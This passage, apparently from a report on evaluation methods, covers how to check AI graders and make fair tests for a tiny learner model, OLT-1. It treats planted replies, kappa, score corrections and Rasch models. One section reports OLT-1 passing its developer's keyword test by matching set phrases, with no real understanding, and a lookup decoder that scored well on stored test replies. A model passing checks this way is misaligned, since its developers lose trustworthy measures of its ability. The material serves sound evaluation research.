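The four cells can't show which rubric is right. A rubric that passed every reply would raise the score enormously but be useless. To find out whether the extra passes are deserved, the developer needs replies whose quality is known.

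### Plant replies of known quality

The simplest way to get such replies is to write them and mix them in with the learner's own. The planted replies in the table would suit a learner that has covered floating and sinking but not money.

| Question | Planted reply | Fair verdict | Likely fault if the verdict differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does ice float on water? | "Yes, ice floats on water." | Pass | The grader is too harsh in general |
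| Does ice float on water? | "floats. less dense." | Pass | It prefers full sentences |
| Does ice float on water? | "No, ice sinks because cold things are heavy." | Fail | It rewards fluent wording |
| Does ice float on water? | "I don't know." | Fail | It accepts abstentions on any topic |
| What is a bank loan? | "I don't know." | Pass | It ignores or can't apply the rule about unfamiliar topics |
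| Either question | An empty reply | Fail | It accepts anything, or the program miscounts missing replies |

A developer can also replace the whole learner with a simple program. A program that always gives a correct answer should score close to 100%, and one that always gives a wrong answer or an empty reply should score close to zero. One that always answers "I don't know" should pass only on the questions outside the learner's scope.

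The earlier equation for the measured pass rate gives a score of s for the program that is always right and f for the one that is always wrong. If those scores are 40% and 5%, a learner that scores 28% is right about 66% of the time, provided that the grader treats its replies like the planted ones.

Answers planted to test a grader often don't resemble the learner's real replies. If the planted answers are polished sentences and the learner writes in fragments, the test reveals little about how the grader scores the learner. Making small changes to the learner's real replies, such as swapping "floats" for "sinks", keeps the style realistic.

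Rao and Callison-Burch used a similar idea to test graders. They created 100 chatbot conversations with known labels. Some conversations combined qualities that usually don't go together, such as false content and natural wording. Gemini 3 Flash judged factual accuracy correctly 87% of the time. On four graded qualities, including helpfulness and naturalness, it chose the exact level only 38 to 58% of the time, though it was usually within one step. It recognised 70% of the replies that were too short but only 14% of those that were too long. A grader can be dependable on one criterion and poor on another, so a developer should check the results for each kind of planted reply separately.

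#### Why six test cases prove little

When Josh T tried 15 possible replacements for Qwen on the same six difficult replies, Gemma got all six right and Mistral three. If a grader gets n out of n cases right, the lowest accuracy that is still plausible at the usual 95% level is

0.05^(1/n)

For six cases, this is about 61%.

| Cases, all graded correctly | Lowest plausible accuracy |
|---|---|
| 6 | 61% |
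| 20 | 86% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |

The comparison with Mistral is weak too, because the two models differed on only three replies. If they were equally accurate, all three differences would favour Gemma by chance one time in eight.

A perfect score is even less impressive when the model was chosen as the best of many. If all 15 models were right 61% of the time, the chance that at least one would get six out of six would be about 54%.

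He doesn't say how many of the six replies deserved to fail. If none did, a grader that passed everything would also have scored six out of six. Even with three correct and three wrong replies, each type of error would be tested on only three replies, and a grader that judged all three correctly could plausibly have an accuracy as low as 37% on that type. A useful test needs at least a few dozen correct replies and a few dozen wrong ones.

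### Have people label a sample

The realism of planted replies depends on who writes them, so the next step is to have people label a random sample of the learner's own replies without seeing the grader's verdicts.

A high rate of agreement with these labels can be misleading. If 90 of 100 replies are wrong and the grader calls every reply bad, it agrees with people 90% of the time without distinguishing between good and bad replies at all. A measure called Cohen's κ (kappa) corrects for this:

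κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

In this case, chance agreement is also 90%, so κ is 0. The difference s − f is also 0, because the grader passes no replies, correct or wrong. OLT-1's developer believed that Qwen used "bad" as its default verdict, and such a grader can look accurate when the learner is weak.

Norman and colleagues recommend κ as the main figure after testing 21 graders. On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot replies that experts compared in pairs, raw agreement was 34 to 41 points higher than κ for every grader. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people 84.9% of the time but had a κ of only 0.51. The paper attributes the gap to chance agreement, but chance can't explain all of it. If chance agreement were one third, as the paper assumes, 84.9% would give a κ of about 0.77. The raw figure also leaves out pairs that people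 called a tie, while κ probably includes them. The recommendation is still sound, but the size of the gap is a poor guide to how much chance inflates agreement.

#### A consistent grader can be consistently wrong

Norman and colleagues also show that repeating the grading is no substitute for labels, because a grader that always makes the same mistake is perfectly repeatable. Qwen3 8B, the grader with the strong preference for one position, had the highest repeatability in the study, 0.992 out of 1, but its κ was only 0.29 on JudgeBench, a set of questions with objectively correct answers.

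They propose a minimum set of checks for anyone who plans to use an AI grader:

- Report κ or a similar measure next to raw agreement.
- Show each pair of replies in both orders and measure any preference for a position.
- Run the grader at least three times on the same material, without reusing stored answers.
- Test it on at least two benchmarks, one based on people's preferences and one on correct answers.
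- If its repeatability is above 0.95, confirm that its preference for a position is below 0.10 before calling it reliable.

The checks on order apply to graders that compare two replies. A teacher loop usually grades one reply at a time, so a closer equivalent is to reverse the order of the verdicts in the rubric.

Passing these checks wouldn't show that a grader suits a particular learner. In the study's results, Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. If a grader's rank changes that much between two public benchmarks, it may change again on three-word replies from a very small model.

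### Correct the score

Once people have labelled some replies, the developer can estimate s and f and solve the equation for the measured pass rate:

p = (q − f) ÷ (s − f)

Statisticians call this the Rogan-Gladen estimator, after Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen, who published it in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test.

Suppose people label 100 replies as correct and 100 as wrong, and the grader passes 45 of the correct replies and 5 of the wrong ones. Then s is 0.45 and f is 0.05. If the learner's measured pass rate is 25%, the estimated share of its replies that are correct is (0.25 − 0.05) ÷ (0.45 − 0.05), or 50%, twice the measured rate.

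This estimate is much less certain than the raw score, because s and f come from samples and the division by s − f enlarges every error. The paper by Lee and colleagues that supplied the equation also gives the margin of error. In its simplest form, it is

1.96 × √[q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)²f(1 − f)/m₀ + p²s(1 − s)/m₁] ÷ (s − f)

Here n is the number of replies used to measure the pass rate, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of wrong and correct replies that people labelled. The table applies this to the example.

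| Replies graded by the AI | Raw score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25% ± 8 | 50% ± 25 |
| 1,000 | 25% ± 3 | 50% ± 15 |
| Unlimited | 25% | 50% ± 13 |

The raw score is precise but biased. The corrected score is right on average, but after about a thousand replies, more AI grading barely improves it, and only more human labels would make it noticeably more precise.

#### Is the correction worth it?

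With a grader this harsh, it may be better to ignore the AI's verdicts. If the 200 labelled replies are a random sample of what the learner wrote, the share that people called correct is an estimate of p, with a margin of 7 points. Lee and colleagues worked out when correcting an unlimited number of AI verdicts beats using the same labels directly. A grader that is equally accurate on correct and wrong replies must be right at least 85% of the time, even in the most favourable case, where the learner is right half the time. None of the seven graders they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two replies, was accurate enough, though GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on a different benchmark.

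Another method, PPI++, starts from the human labels and uses the AI's verdicts only to refine them:

estimate = h + λ(q − q′)

h is the share of labelled replies that people called correct, q is the AI's pass rate on all replies, and q′ is its pass rate on the labelled ones. The weight λ depends on how informative the grader is. Suppose people call 50% of the 200 replies correct and the AI passes 27% of those 200 but 25% of all replies. The labelled sample was probably slightly easier than average, so the method lowers the estimate. In this example λ is about 0.53, which gives 49%, with a margin of about 6 points. With a useless grader, λ would be close to zero and the method would simply return the human figure.

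The Rogan-Gladen correction can be reused as the learner improves, as long as the grader's errors depend only on whether a reply is right. If the learner goes from 50% to 70% correct, the old values of s and f still apply. The developer can therefore correct scores for several versions without new labels, whereas PPI++ needs fresh labels for each version.

### When one correction does not fit every reply

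A grader's errors often depend on more than whether an answer is correct. Suppose the grader in the example passes 70% of correct full sentences but only 20% of correct fragments. If the labelled sample contained equal numbers of each, s would be 0.45. The next table shows the effect of the same correction on learners that each answer correctly 50% of the time but differ in how often they write fragments.

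| Correct replies written as fragments | Real value of s | Measured pass rate | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.60 | 32.5% | 69% |
| 50% | 0.45 | 25% | 50% |
| 80% | 0.30 | 17.5% | 31% |

A learner that picks up the teacher's full sentences would appear to improve by 19 points without learning anything new. To avoid this, the developer can estimate s and f separately for each type of reply, correct each pass rate and average the results, weighted by how common each type is. This requires enough labelled replies of every type.

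*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* reports a real case in which a shared correction made matters worse. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B, answered biology questions with known answers, and a larger model, Mistral Large, graded their responses. Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate, but s − f was only 0.09 for its responses and 0.38 for Qwen's.

| Method | Estimated difference, Gemma minus Qwen | 95% range |
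|---|---|---|
| Raw AI verdicts | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| One correction for both models | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| A separate correction for each | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

No formula can recover much when a grader's verdicts hardly distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The shared correction nearly tripled the apparent gap in favour of the weaker model. Separate corrections avoided that confident error but gave a range too wide to be useful. PPI++ correctly favoured the stronger model but overstated the difference.

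The paper recommends reporting s, f and s − f for each model, with their ranges, before using any correction. If s − f is close to zero, or clearly differs between two models or two versions of one learner, the developer should make a weaker claim.

### Test repairs on the same labels

Human labels also show whether a change to the grader helps, which is hard to predict from its design. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a study for the policy research institute RAND, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) compared five ways of using AI graders. They tested the graders on essays, two kinds of biology task and attempts to get models to produce harmful content, all of which experts had scored.

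The simplest method, which gives the grader the whole rubric and asks for one score, did best. It reduced the average error by 9 to 25 percentage points of the scoring scale compared with baseline graders. These figures don't show how much error remained. If the average error fell from 35% to 20% of a five-point range, for example, the grader would still be off by one point on average.

Splitting the rubric into smaller criteria consistently did worse than simpler approaches. Instructions rewritten or optimised by a model also did poorly, often because they fitted artificial test examples too closely. A developer who keeps editing a rubric until the grader gets every planted reply right runs the same risk, so they should set aside some labelled replies and not use them for editing.

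This result seems to conflict with the advice to check one criterion at a time. Rao and Callison-Burch designed Autorubric to check each criterion in a separate request, and Peng and colleagues found that combining several criteria lowered accuracy on programming work. But Peng and colleagues tested clear yes-or-no criteria, while the RAND study used overall scores on open-ended work. A small team has no reason to assume that either result will hold for its own learner, and can test both methods on the same labelled replies.

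Autorubric adds features that help locate a fault. It calculates agreement with human labels for each criterion, so a developer can see whether the grader misjudges truth, completeness or style. It also lets the grader answer "cannot assess", and the developer decides whether such a criterion is skipped, earns partial credit or earns none. Qwen had no such option when it couldn't tell whether a topic was familiar to OLT-1.

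The software can also show the grader worked examples, with a balanced mix of verdicts to avoid biasing it toward failing replies. Over 819 decisions on college chemistry answers, five examples raised accuracy from 78.0% to 80.7%. They corrected 54 wrong decisions but made 32 correct ones wrong, so even a change that improves overall accuracy needs checking for new errors.

A simple adjustment can remove much of a numerical grader's severity. Sunkavalli compared AI scores with human scores on a sample of essays and shifted all the AI scores by the average difference. Most of the benefit came from the first ten essays. Across the twelve graders, the typical error fell from 191 points out of 1,000 to 167 with 10 essays and to 160 with 100. The shift removed the average bias but did not make the graders better at telling essays apart. For one very harsh grader, it reduced false fails from 56%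 to 10% of all essays but raised false passes from 1% to 16%.

A grader can also change after the developer has checked it. In Sunkavalli's study, having the old and new versions score the same 20 essays gave at least an 86% chance of detecting four of the five version changes. The smallest change, of 19 points, required about 100 essays. A small team can keep a few dozen labelled replies and have the grader score them again whenever its model or instructions change.

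### Estimate ability, difficulty and severity together

The many-facet Rasch model, introduced earlier for a plain pass or fail, can separate the learner from the grader without changing one thing at a time. With three verdicts, such as bad, awkward and good, it becomes

log (chance of verdict k ÷ chance of the next lower verdict) = θ − δ − α − τₖ

As before, θ is the learner's ability, δ the question's difficulty and α the grader's severity. One threshold τ now separates bad from awkward, and another separates awkward from good.

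The calculation compares results that share all but one of these causes. Suppose two learners answer the same questions, and two graders each score all the replies. For simplicity, the questions are equally hard and the graders mark each reply pass or fail.

| | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|
| Learner 1 | 50% | 27% |
| Learner 2 | 73% | 50% |

Learner 1's replies are the same in both columns, so the difference in its scores implies that grader B is about one unit more severe than grader A. Both learners answered the same questions with the same grader, so the difference in their scores implies that learner 2 is about one unit more able than learner 1. From these two differences, the model predicts that learner 2 will score 50% with grader B. If learner 2 scored 20% instead, the model wouldn't fit, and grader B might be marking down something particular to that learner's replies, such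 as fragments.

Telling a faulty grader from a weak learner requires overlap, which an ordinary teacher loop lacks. Graders have to score some of the same replies, and learners have to answer some of the same questions, so that a chain of shared items connects all the results. If grader A scores only learner 1 on easy questions and grader B scores only learner 2 on hard ones, no calculation can show whether a difference in scores comes from the graders, the learners or the questions.

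Even with overlap, the model measures only how severe the graders are compared with each other. If both are too harsh by the same amount, they look normal, so people have to grade some of the replies to set the scale.

Sachdeva and Boudol measured the severity of AI models as raters of hate speech. They used comments that people had rated on ten survey items, held fixed the human estimates of how hateful each comment was and how hard each item was to endorse, and estimated only the AI raters' severity. Across 33 models, the more capable ones tended to have a higher threshold for marking a comment as hateful, with a correlation of 0.52.

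The developer can also use the model to check whether graders use the verdicts sensibly. Each higher verdict should have a higher threshold. For three of the ten items, the AI raters' thresholds followed no clear order, even though the raters agreed well with each other on one of those items. If the same happened with OLT-1's three verdicts, "awkward" would not be the most likely verdict for any reply, and the developer would do better to use only pass and fail.

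*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) also applies this approach, fitting separate models to human and AI ratings of summaries. It checks how closely the predicted ratings match the real ones, whether the results reliably distinguish summaries, and whether raters use all five scores.

The standard model assumes that all graders are equally consistent and that all questions separate strong learners from weak ones equally well, according to *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026). Newer versions relax these assumptions but require estimating more quantities.

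A grader's severity can also vary with the quality of the work, which a single severity figure doesn't show. Sunkavalli found that as essay quality rose, AI graders became harsher on two of four sets of English essays and more lenient on another. A grader's severity on strong replies may therefore be a poor guide to its severity on a beginner's.

OLT-1's developer nearly had the data for a simple version of this analysis. The same model scored far higher with Gemma as its teacher than with Qwen, but each teacher apparently wrote its own questions, so the difficulty of the questions and the severity of the grading changed together. If Gemma had regraded the replies that Qwen had already scored, the developer could have measured how much harsher Qwen was, and could then have used a few dozen human labels to check which teacher graded more accurately.

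## What is a fair test for a model at an early stage?

A fair test leaves out difficulties unrelated to the ability being tested, but a learner without that ability still fails it. Fitting the questions to the learner's stage removes many of these difficulties. It also makes it easy to accidentally write a test that a learner can pass by matching familiar phrases. OLT-1's developer wrote such a test when he replaced his AI teacher with fixed rules. To guard against this, a developer needs questions the learner hasn't seen, preferably written by someone else, and controls, which are programs that lack the ability and should therefore fail.

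### Competence and performance

Competence is what a system can do, and performance is what it does on a particular task. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction in 1965. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, gives the example of a native English speaker who accidentally says "I swimmed yesterday". The speaker knows the past tense of "swim", so the slip is a failure of performance only.

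A test can mislead when a model passes as well as when it fails. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, contrast a student who passes a test by cheating with one who knows the material but fails from anxiety. They argue that researchers readily suspect a language model of passing without having the ability being tested, but tend to accept its failures as proof that it lacks that ability.

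Psychologists who study infants have long had to deal with misleading failures. Babies drop their toys without seeming to worry about where the toys will go, which might mean they don't know that unsupported objects fall, or just that they have poor control of their hands. Firestone describes an experiment that required only looking. Babies of four and a half months stared longer at an object floating in mid-air than at one resting on a surface, as if they had expected the floating object to fall.

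Firestone wants the same care in comparisons between people and machines. He suggests that researchers give the machine human limits, give people the machine's limits, or choose different materials for each. For example, some image-recognition programs must pick from a fixed list of labels, and they confidently label certain meaningless patterns "crossword puzzle". When people also had to choose from such labels, they picked the programs' seemingly bizarre answers more often than chance would predict.

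Matching a test to a learner's stage is most like choosing different materials for different subjects in an experiment. Researchers who study how rewards affect learning may give rats water, children stickers and adults money, because they would learn nothing about learning in rats by offering them dollars. Similarly, a question in adult language may be a poor measure of what a beginner knows about floating and sinking.

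### How much ability can a test hide?

Psychologists call difficulties that are irrelevant to what a test measures auxiliary task demands. Hu and Frank (2024) illustrate them with an arithmetic test in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*. Using larger numbers makes a sum harder in a way that is relevant to the test, while turning the sum into a story adds a separate reading task. Hu and Frank describe a test with fewer auxiliary demands as purer, which isn't necessarily easier or more lenient.

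The purpose of a test determines which demands are irrelevant. Qwen asked OLT-1 why ice floats but metal sinks. The part about metal was irrelevant if the developer wanted to know whether OLT-1 could explain floating, but relevant if he wanted to know whether it could compare two materials.

Hu and Frank tested whether extra demands hurt weak models more than strong ones. They used 13 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, none of them trained to follow instructions. For each of four abilities, they compared a more demanding evaluation method with a less demanding one. The p-values in the table give the probability of a trend at least as strong as the one observed if model size had no effect on the gap between the methods.

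| Ability | More demanding method | Less demanding method | Did the gap shrink as models grew? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing number patterns | Write the missing digits | Compare the probabilities of several given answers | Yes (p = 0.009) |
| Resisting a tempting wrong answer | Write the answer | Compare the probabilities of the right and the tempting answer | Not significantly |
| Predicting the last word of a passage | Respond to a question about the next word | Read off the word's probability after the passage | Yes (p = 0.005) |
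| Recognising grammatical sentences | Reply "1" or "2" when asked which sentence is better | Compare the two sentences' probabilities | Yes (p = 0.046) |

For the abilities with right and wrong answers, they measured the gap in log odds:

gap = log (odds of success, less demanding) − log (odds of success, more demanding)

A small model that succeeds 60% of the time with the easier method and 20% with the harder one has a gap of about 1.8 in log-odds. A large model that succeeds 90% and 80% of the time has a gap of about 0.8.

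They also tested one model, OLMo 7B, at ten points during its training. On number patterns and word prediction, the less demanding method showed progress earlier. A developer who used only the more demanding method would have concluded that the model learned these skills later than it did.

In the Pythia family, however, the gap hardly changed with size. On grammar, neither Pythia nor OLMo did appreciably better than guessing when asked directly, at any size tested. The results on number patterns may also have another explanation. A model that hasn't learned the pattern will sometimes favour the right answer from a list but will almost never write it unaided, so guessing alone can produce a large gap in weak models. The grammar result avoids this problem because guessing scores 50% with both methods, but its p-value is only just below the usual limit of 0.05.

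A later and much larger study, Chen and Jumelet's *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026), supports the grammar result. It used 121,305 pairs of sentences in 101 languages. In the seven languages with the most text on the web, the gap for Google's Gemma 3 models without training in following instructions shrank from 47 percentage points at 1 billion parameters to 7 points at 27 billion. For the versions with that training, it shrank from 23 points to 4.

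The choice of method can completely change the picture of a model. Across all the languages, Llama 3 8B without instruction training gave the correct sentence the higher probability 81% of the time, but picked it only 55% of the time when asked. Suppose a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest. Its score is then

score = k + (1 − k) ÷ 2

By this formula, Llama knew about 62% of the answers according to one method and 9% according to the other.

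But asking a model directly sometimes gives a higher score than comparing probabilities. The instruction-trained version of Gemma 4 scored 82% when asked and 76% when its probabilities were compared. One possible reason is that Chen and Jumelet presented the sentences to such models in a chat format, which may have disturbed their probabilities. The study also covers only one area of grammar, agreement between a subject and its verb or participle. The smallest model in either study has about 350 times as many parameters as OLT-1, so applying the trend to a learner that small is an extrapolation.

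### Is every failure the test's fault?

A developer who believes in a learner can always find another reason why a test was unfair. If the developer blames every failure on the test, no result could show that the learner lacks an ability.

This worry has led to a dispute about grammar. Dentella, Günther and Leivada reported that three language models judged sentences at close to chance and gave unstable answers. Hu and colleagues compared sentence probabilities instead, and concluded that models largely agree with people. In *Reply to Hu et al*, Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024) object that using different standards for people and models overestimates the models. They have a point, since the people in the original experiments had to judge sentences explicitly. Comparing sentence probabilities may show what a model has learned about grammar, but it can't show that the model does the human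 task equally well.

Under Millière and Rathkopf's stricter standard for excusing a failure, a demand counts as auxiliary only if it lowers performance and is conceptually separate from the ability being tested. The developer can test the first condition by experiment. The second depends on how the ability is defined, so the developer should decide it before seeing the scores.

They apply this to a dispute about analogies. Language models can complete patterns of letters about as well as people, but the models did worse when Lewis and Mitchell shuffled the alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lack a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions, which models do badly without a program to help. If they are right, a model that can run such a program should see its score drop much less when the alphabet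 is shuffled. An equally large drop would make counting a poor explanation.

Removing demands can also confirm that an ability is missing. Firestone gives the example of Nim Chimpsky, a chimpanzee whom researchers raised among people and taught American Sign Language because chimpanzees can't pronounce English. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. His failure to learn it is better evidence about chimpanzees' capacity for language than their inability to speak.

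Kim and colleagues trained nine image-recognition programs to tell whether two simple shapes were the same. All did little or no better than guessing. On one version of the problem, people needed six examples, while the best program was not significantly above chance after a million. Firestone thinks the programs really lack this ability, because the pictures were simple, there were only two possible answers, and even ducklings can do similar tasks.

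In the language study, too, the largest model of each family scored only 61 to 69% in the 36 languages with the least text on the web, even when it just had to assign probabilities. Guessing would score 50%. Each time a developer removes a plausible obstacle and the score stays low, it becomes more likely that the model has a real weakness.

### How OLT-1 passed its developer's own test

After giving up on AI teachers, Josh T wrote a grading program called Discovery. Each rule pairs a question with words that a correct reply must contain, such as "origin" for "what is your name?". On the first run, OLT-1 passed 94.6% of the tests in the most basic tier, and it later passed 100% of both tiers. When the developer then typed "how are you", OLT-1 answered "i don't know".

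OLT-1's decoder, the part that produces replies, searched the question for set phrases. It returned "hello" if it found "hello" and "one two three" if it found "count to three." Its phrase lists, none of which included "how are you", matched the grader's keyword lists, so it could pass without using the encoder, the part that is supposed to recognise concepts.

Keyword rules can also accept wrong answers. "Ice does not float in water" contains both words that the rule for "does ice float?" requires, so it would pass.

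The developer had already caught a similar problem when he compared five decoders on 400 pairs of questions and replies. One decoder looked up stored replies, and the test replies came from the same store. It scored 0.246 on F1, a measure of accuracy, while the next best scored 0.024. He still rejected the lookup decoder because looking up answers isn't understanding. Millière and Rathkopf make the same distinction using a table of memorised sums, which can't help with a sum that isn't in it.

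Josh T then rewrote the decoder so that the concepts the encoder detected determined the reply. The score on the basic tier dropped to 43.6%. "Hello" did not activate the concept of greeting because all 15 training examples for greeting were dictionary definitions, and none contained "hello". "Thank you" activated refusal at full strength because 53 of its 55 training examples were sentences such as "i will decline your offer".

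In this case, the low score reflected a real weakness in the learner. The encoder failed even though the test was about as undemanding as possible. The developer could see which concepts each phrase activated, so OLT-1 didn't have to put anything into words.

He removed the 53 mislabelled examples, added 157 examples of ordinary usage and retrained the encoder for three minutes. OLT-1 then passed all 280 tests in the basic tier and all 137 in the next. It answered "how are you" with "i am doing fine. what would you like to explore?"

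None of these figures is a correction to the 58% from the earlier re-test, because the system, the questions and the grader had all changed. According to Josh T, in *Origin Part 5*, a single network with 637,000 parameters had been producing the replies. He replaced it with a program that sends each question to one of several small specialists, and rebuilt the decoder again before the final score.

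#### Is the final 100% sound?

The last result is better evidence than the first 100%, because the decoder no longer chose its replies by searching for phrases. But the objection still partly applies.

The new training examples included "hello", "bye" and "thank you", three phrases the encoder had just failed on. It would probably recognise those phrases after this training even if it still missed other greetings. The developer doesn't report testing it on wordings he had kept out of the training data.

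The replies were also still largely fixed. When he added the concept "rainbow", he wrote its reply himself, and OLT-1 gave the same sentence to both "i saw a rainbow" and "look at that rainbow". A pass on such a question shows that the encoder recognised the topic, but not that the model can explain anything about it.

A separate check found that 296 of the encoder's 305 concepts worked, so nine were faulty while OLT-1 was passing all 417 tests. Either the tests didn't cover those nine properly, or correct replies didn't depend on them.

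The model's answer to "how are you" counts in its favour. Josh T writes that the answer came from the concepts of question and self, not from a new entry in a phrase list. But this is only one question, and he knew about it before he made the repairs.

### Telling a fair test from a lenient one

Simplifying a test usually raises the score, but the developer can't tell from the rise alone whether the test has become fairer or just more lenient. To find out, the developer must also test a second learner that is known to lack the ability. The figures in this table are invented.

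| Test | Pass rate, learner with the ability | Pass rate, learner without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40% | 5% | 35 points |
| Fairer version | 80% | 5% | 75 points |
| More lenient version | 80% | 45% | 35 points |

Both new versions double the able learner's score. Only the fairer one separates the two learners better than the original did, and the improvement is large.

For a small project, the learner without the ability can be a simple program, as in the earlier checks on graders. To expose OLT-1's phrase matching, the developer could have written a program given only the grader's keyword lists. It would have scored close to 100%, showing that the test didn't require understanding.

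Another control keeps the learner but disables the part the test should depend on. The developer could give the decoder the concepts that the encoder detected in a different, randomly chosen question. If OLT-1 were using concepts, its score should fall sharply. With the phrase-matching decoder, the score would have stayed almost the same.

Unseen wordings test whether the learner can go beyond familiar phrases. For each question the learner passes, the developer can write a few others using words and concepts it has learned. "Does ice float?" might become "will ice stay on top of water?" Some versions should change the answer, as "does a rock float?" does, because a learner that says "yes" to any question about floating would pass every version whose answer is still "yes".

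It is better if someone other than the developer writes these questions, because the developer knows which phrases work and may use them without meaning to. The outside writer needs a list of the words and concepts the learner has covered, or the questions may be too hard again. The writer shouldn't see the existing tests, the training examples or the stored replies. For a similar reason, Charpentier and colleagues planned hidden tests for BabyLM, to be released at least two weeks before the deadline, so that entrants couldn't tune their models to the public tests throughout development.

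If a learner passes 100% of its developer's questions but only 60% of an outsider's, familiar wording may account for much of the difference. The outsider's questions may also be harder. To find out how much the wording matters, the developer can have the same outsider reword the original questions without changing their meaning.

### Measuring growth when the rubric changes

A rubric that suits a beginner will be too generous for a more advanced learner, so a staged project has to change its rubric over time. Scores from different stages then can't be compared directly. Educational testing solves this with anchor items, questions that stay in the test from one stage to the next and keep the same grading rules.

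In this invented example, a learner answers the same 100 anchor questions at three stages. The anchor rule passes only complete answers. Each stage also has its own rubric. The stage 1 rubric is the same as the anchor rule, the stage 2 rubric also passes half-right answers, and the stage 3 rubric passes only complete answers that include a reason. Half of the complete answers at stage 3 include one.

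| Stage | Complete answers | Half-right answers | Wrong answers | Score under the stage's rubric | Score under the anchor rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 40 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 30 | 30 | 40 | 60% | 30% |
| 3 | 50 | 20 | 30 | 25% | 50% |

The reported score doubles between stages 1 and 2, although the learner hasn't improved. It then falls by more than half by stage 3, although the number of complete answers rises by 20. The anchor score correctly shows no improvement from stage 1 to 2 and an improvement from stage 2 to 3.

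Using more anchor questions makes it easier to tell a real gain from chance. With 100 questions, the rise from 30% to 50% has a margin of error of about 13 points, so it is unlikely to be chance. With 30 questions, the margin would be about 24 points, so the same rise could be chance.

Anchor questions eventually become too easy to measure further growth, because the learner passes nearly all of them. The usual solution is to overlap the question sets, so that stages 1 and 2 share some questions and stages 2 and 3 share others. This connects all the stages, but each link adds its own error to comparisons between distant stages. The questions also have to stay out of the training data, or the anchor score will rise because the learner has memorised the answers.

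OLT-1's history shows why anchors are needed. Josh T reports that, after the first decoder change, the share of good replies to counting questions rose from 17% to 52% in an overnight run with an AI teacher. He credits the new decoder but doesn't say whether the teacher had the same instructions before and after the change. In the re-test, new instructions and questions had already raised the counting score sharply without any change to the model. The later rise could therefore have come from the decoder, the instructions or both.

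BabyLM uses the same tests throughout training. Entrants must save a copy of their model after every million words of training up to 10 million, then every 10 million up to 100 million, and in most tracks every 100 million up to 1 billion, for a total of up to 28 copies.

### Tests that need no grader

BabyLM's sentence-pair tests don't use AI graders. The learner passes if it assigns a higher probability to "every child has studied" than to "every child have studied". It doesn't have to follow instructions or write a reply, so it can't lose marks for writing in fragments or saying it doesn't know. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, mentions a base model that couldn't answer a false-belief test in the required format but still showed the relevant ability in its probabilities.

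These tests can also mislead. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) points out that a sentence's probability also depends on how likely anyone is to express its message. People talk about the moon far more often than about several moons, so a model that has learned the rule might still assign a higher probability to the faulty "The moon emerge" than to the correct "The moons emerge". Careful test designers avoid this by pairing sentences with the same meaning.

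That remedy doesn't work for tests of knowledge, because a true sentence and a false one can't mean the same thing. A learner may prefer "ice floats on water" to "ice sinks in water" only because "floats on water" appeared more often in its training text. The developer can add a second pair about a rock, for which "sinks" is correct. If the learner must get both pairs right to receive credit, one that always prefers "floats" will receive none.

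A pass also doesn't show how strongly the model prefers the correct sentence. Chen and Jumelet looked at sentence pairs that Gemma 4 got right before its instruction training. At that stage, the median difference between the two sentences' log probabilities was 5.0 for pairs the model later got wrong and 8.0 for pairs it continued to get right. A developer who records this difference could therefore see which abilities are most likely to disappear in the next round of training.

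Some learners, such as a version of OLT-1 that returns fixed replies, don't provide the probabilities needed to compare two arbitrary sentences. The developer can still check whether "hello" activates "greeting" more strongly than "farewell". This check doesn't need a grader, but it tests only the encoder.

A test that compares two given sentences doesn't show whether a learner can hold a conversation. Salhan and colleagues' best learners improved on such tests but still failed on appropriateness and coherence in conversation.
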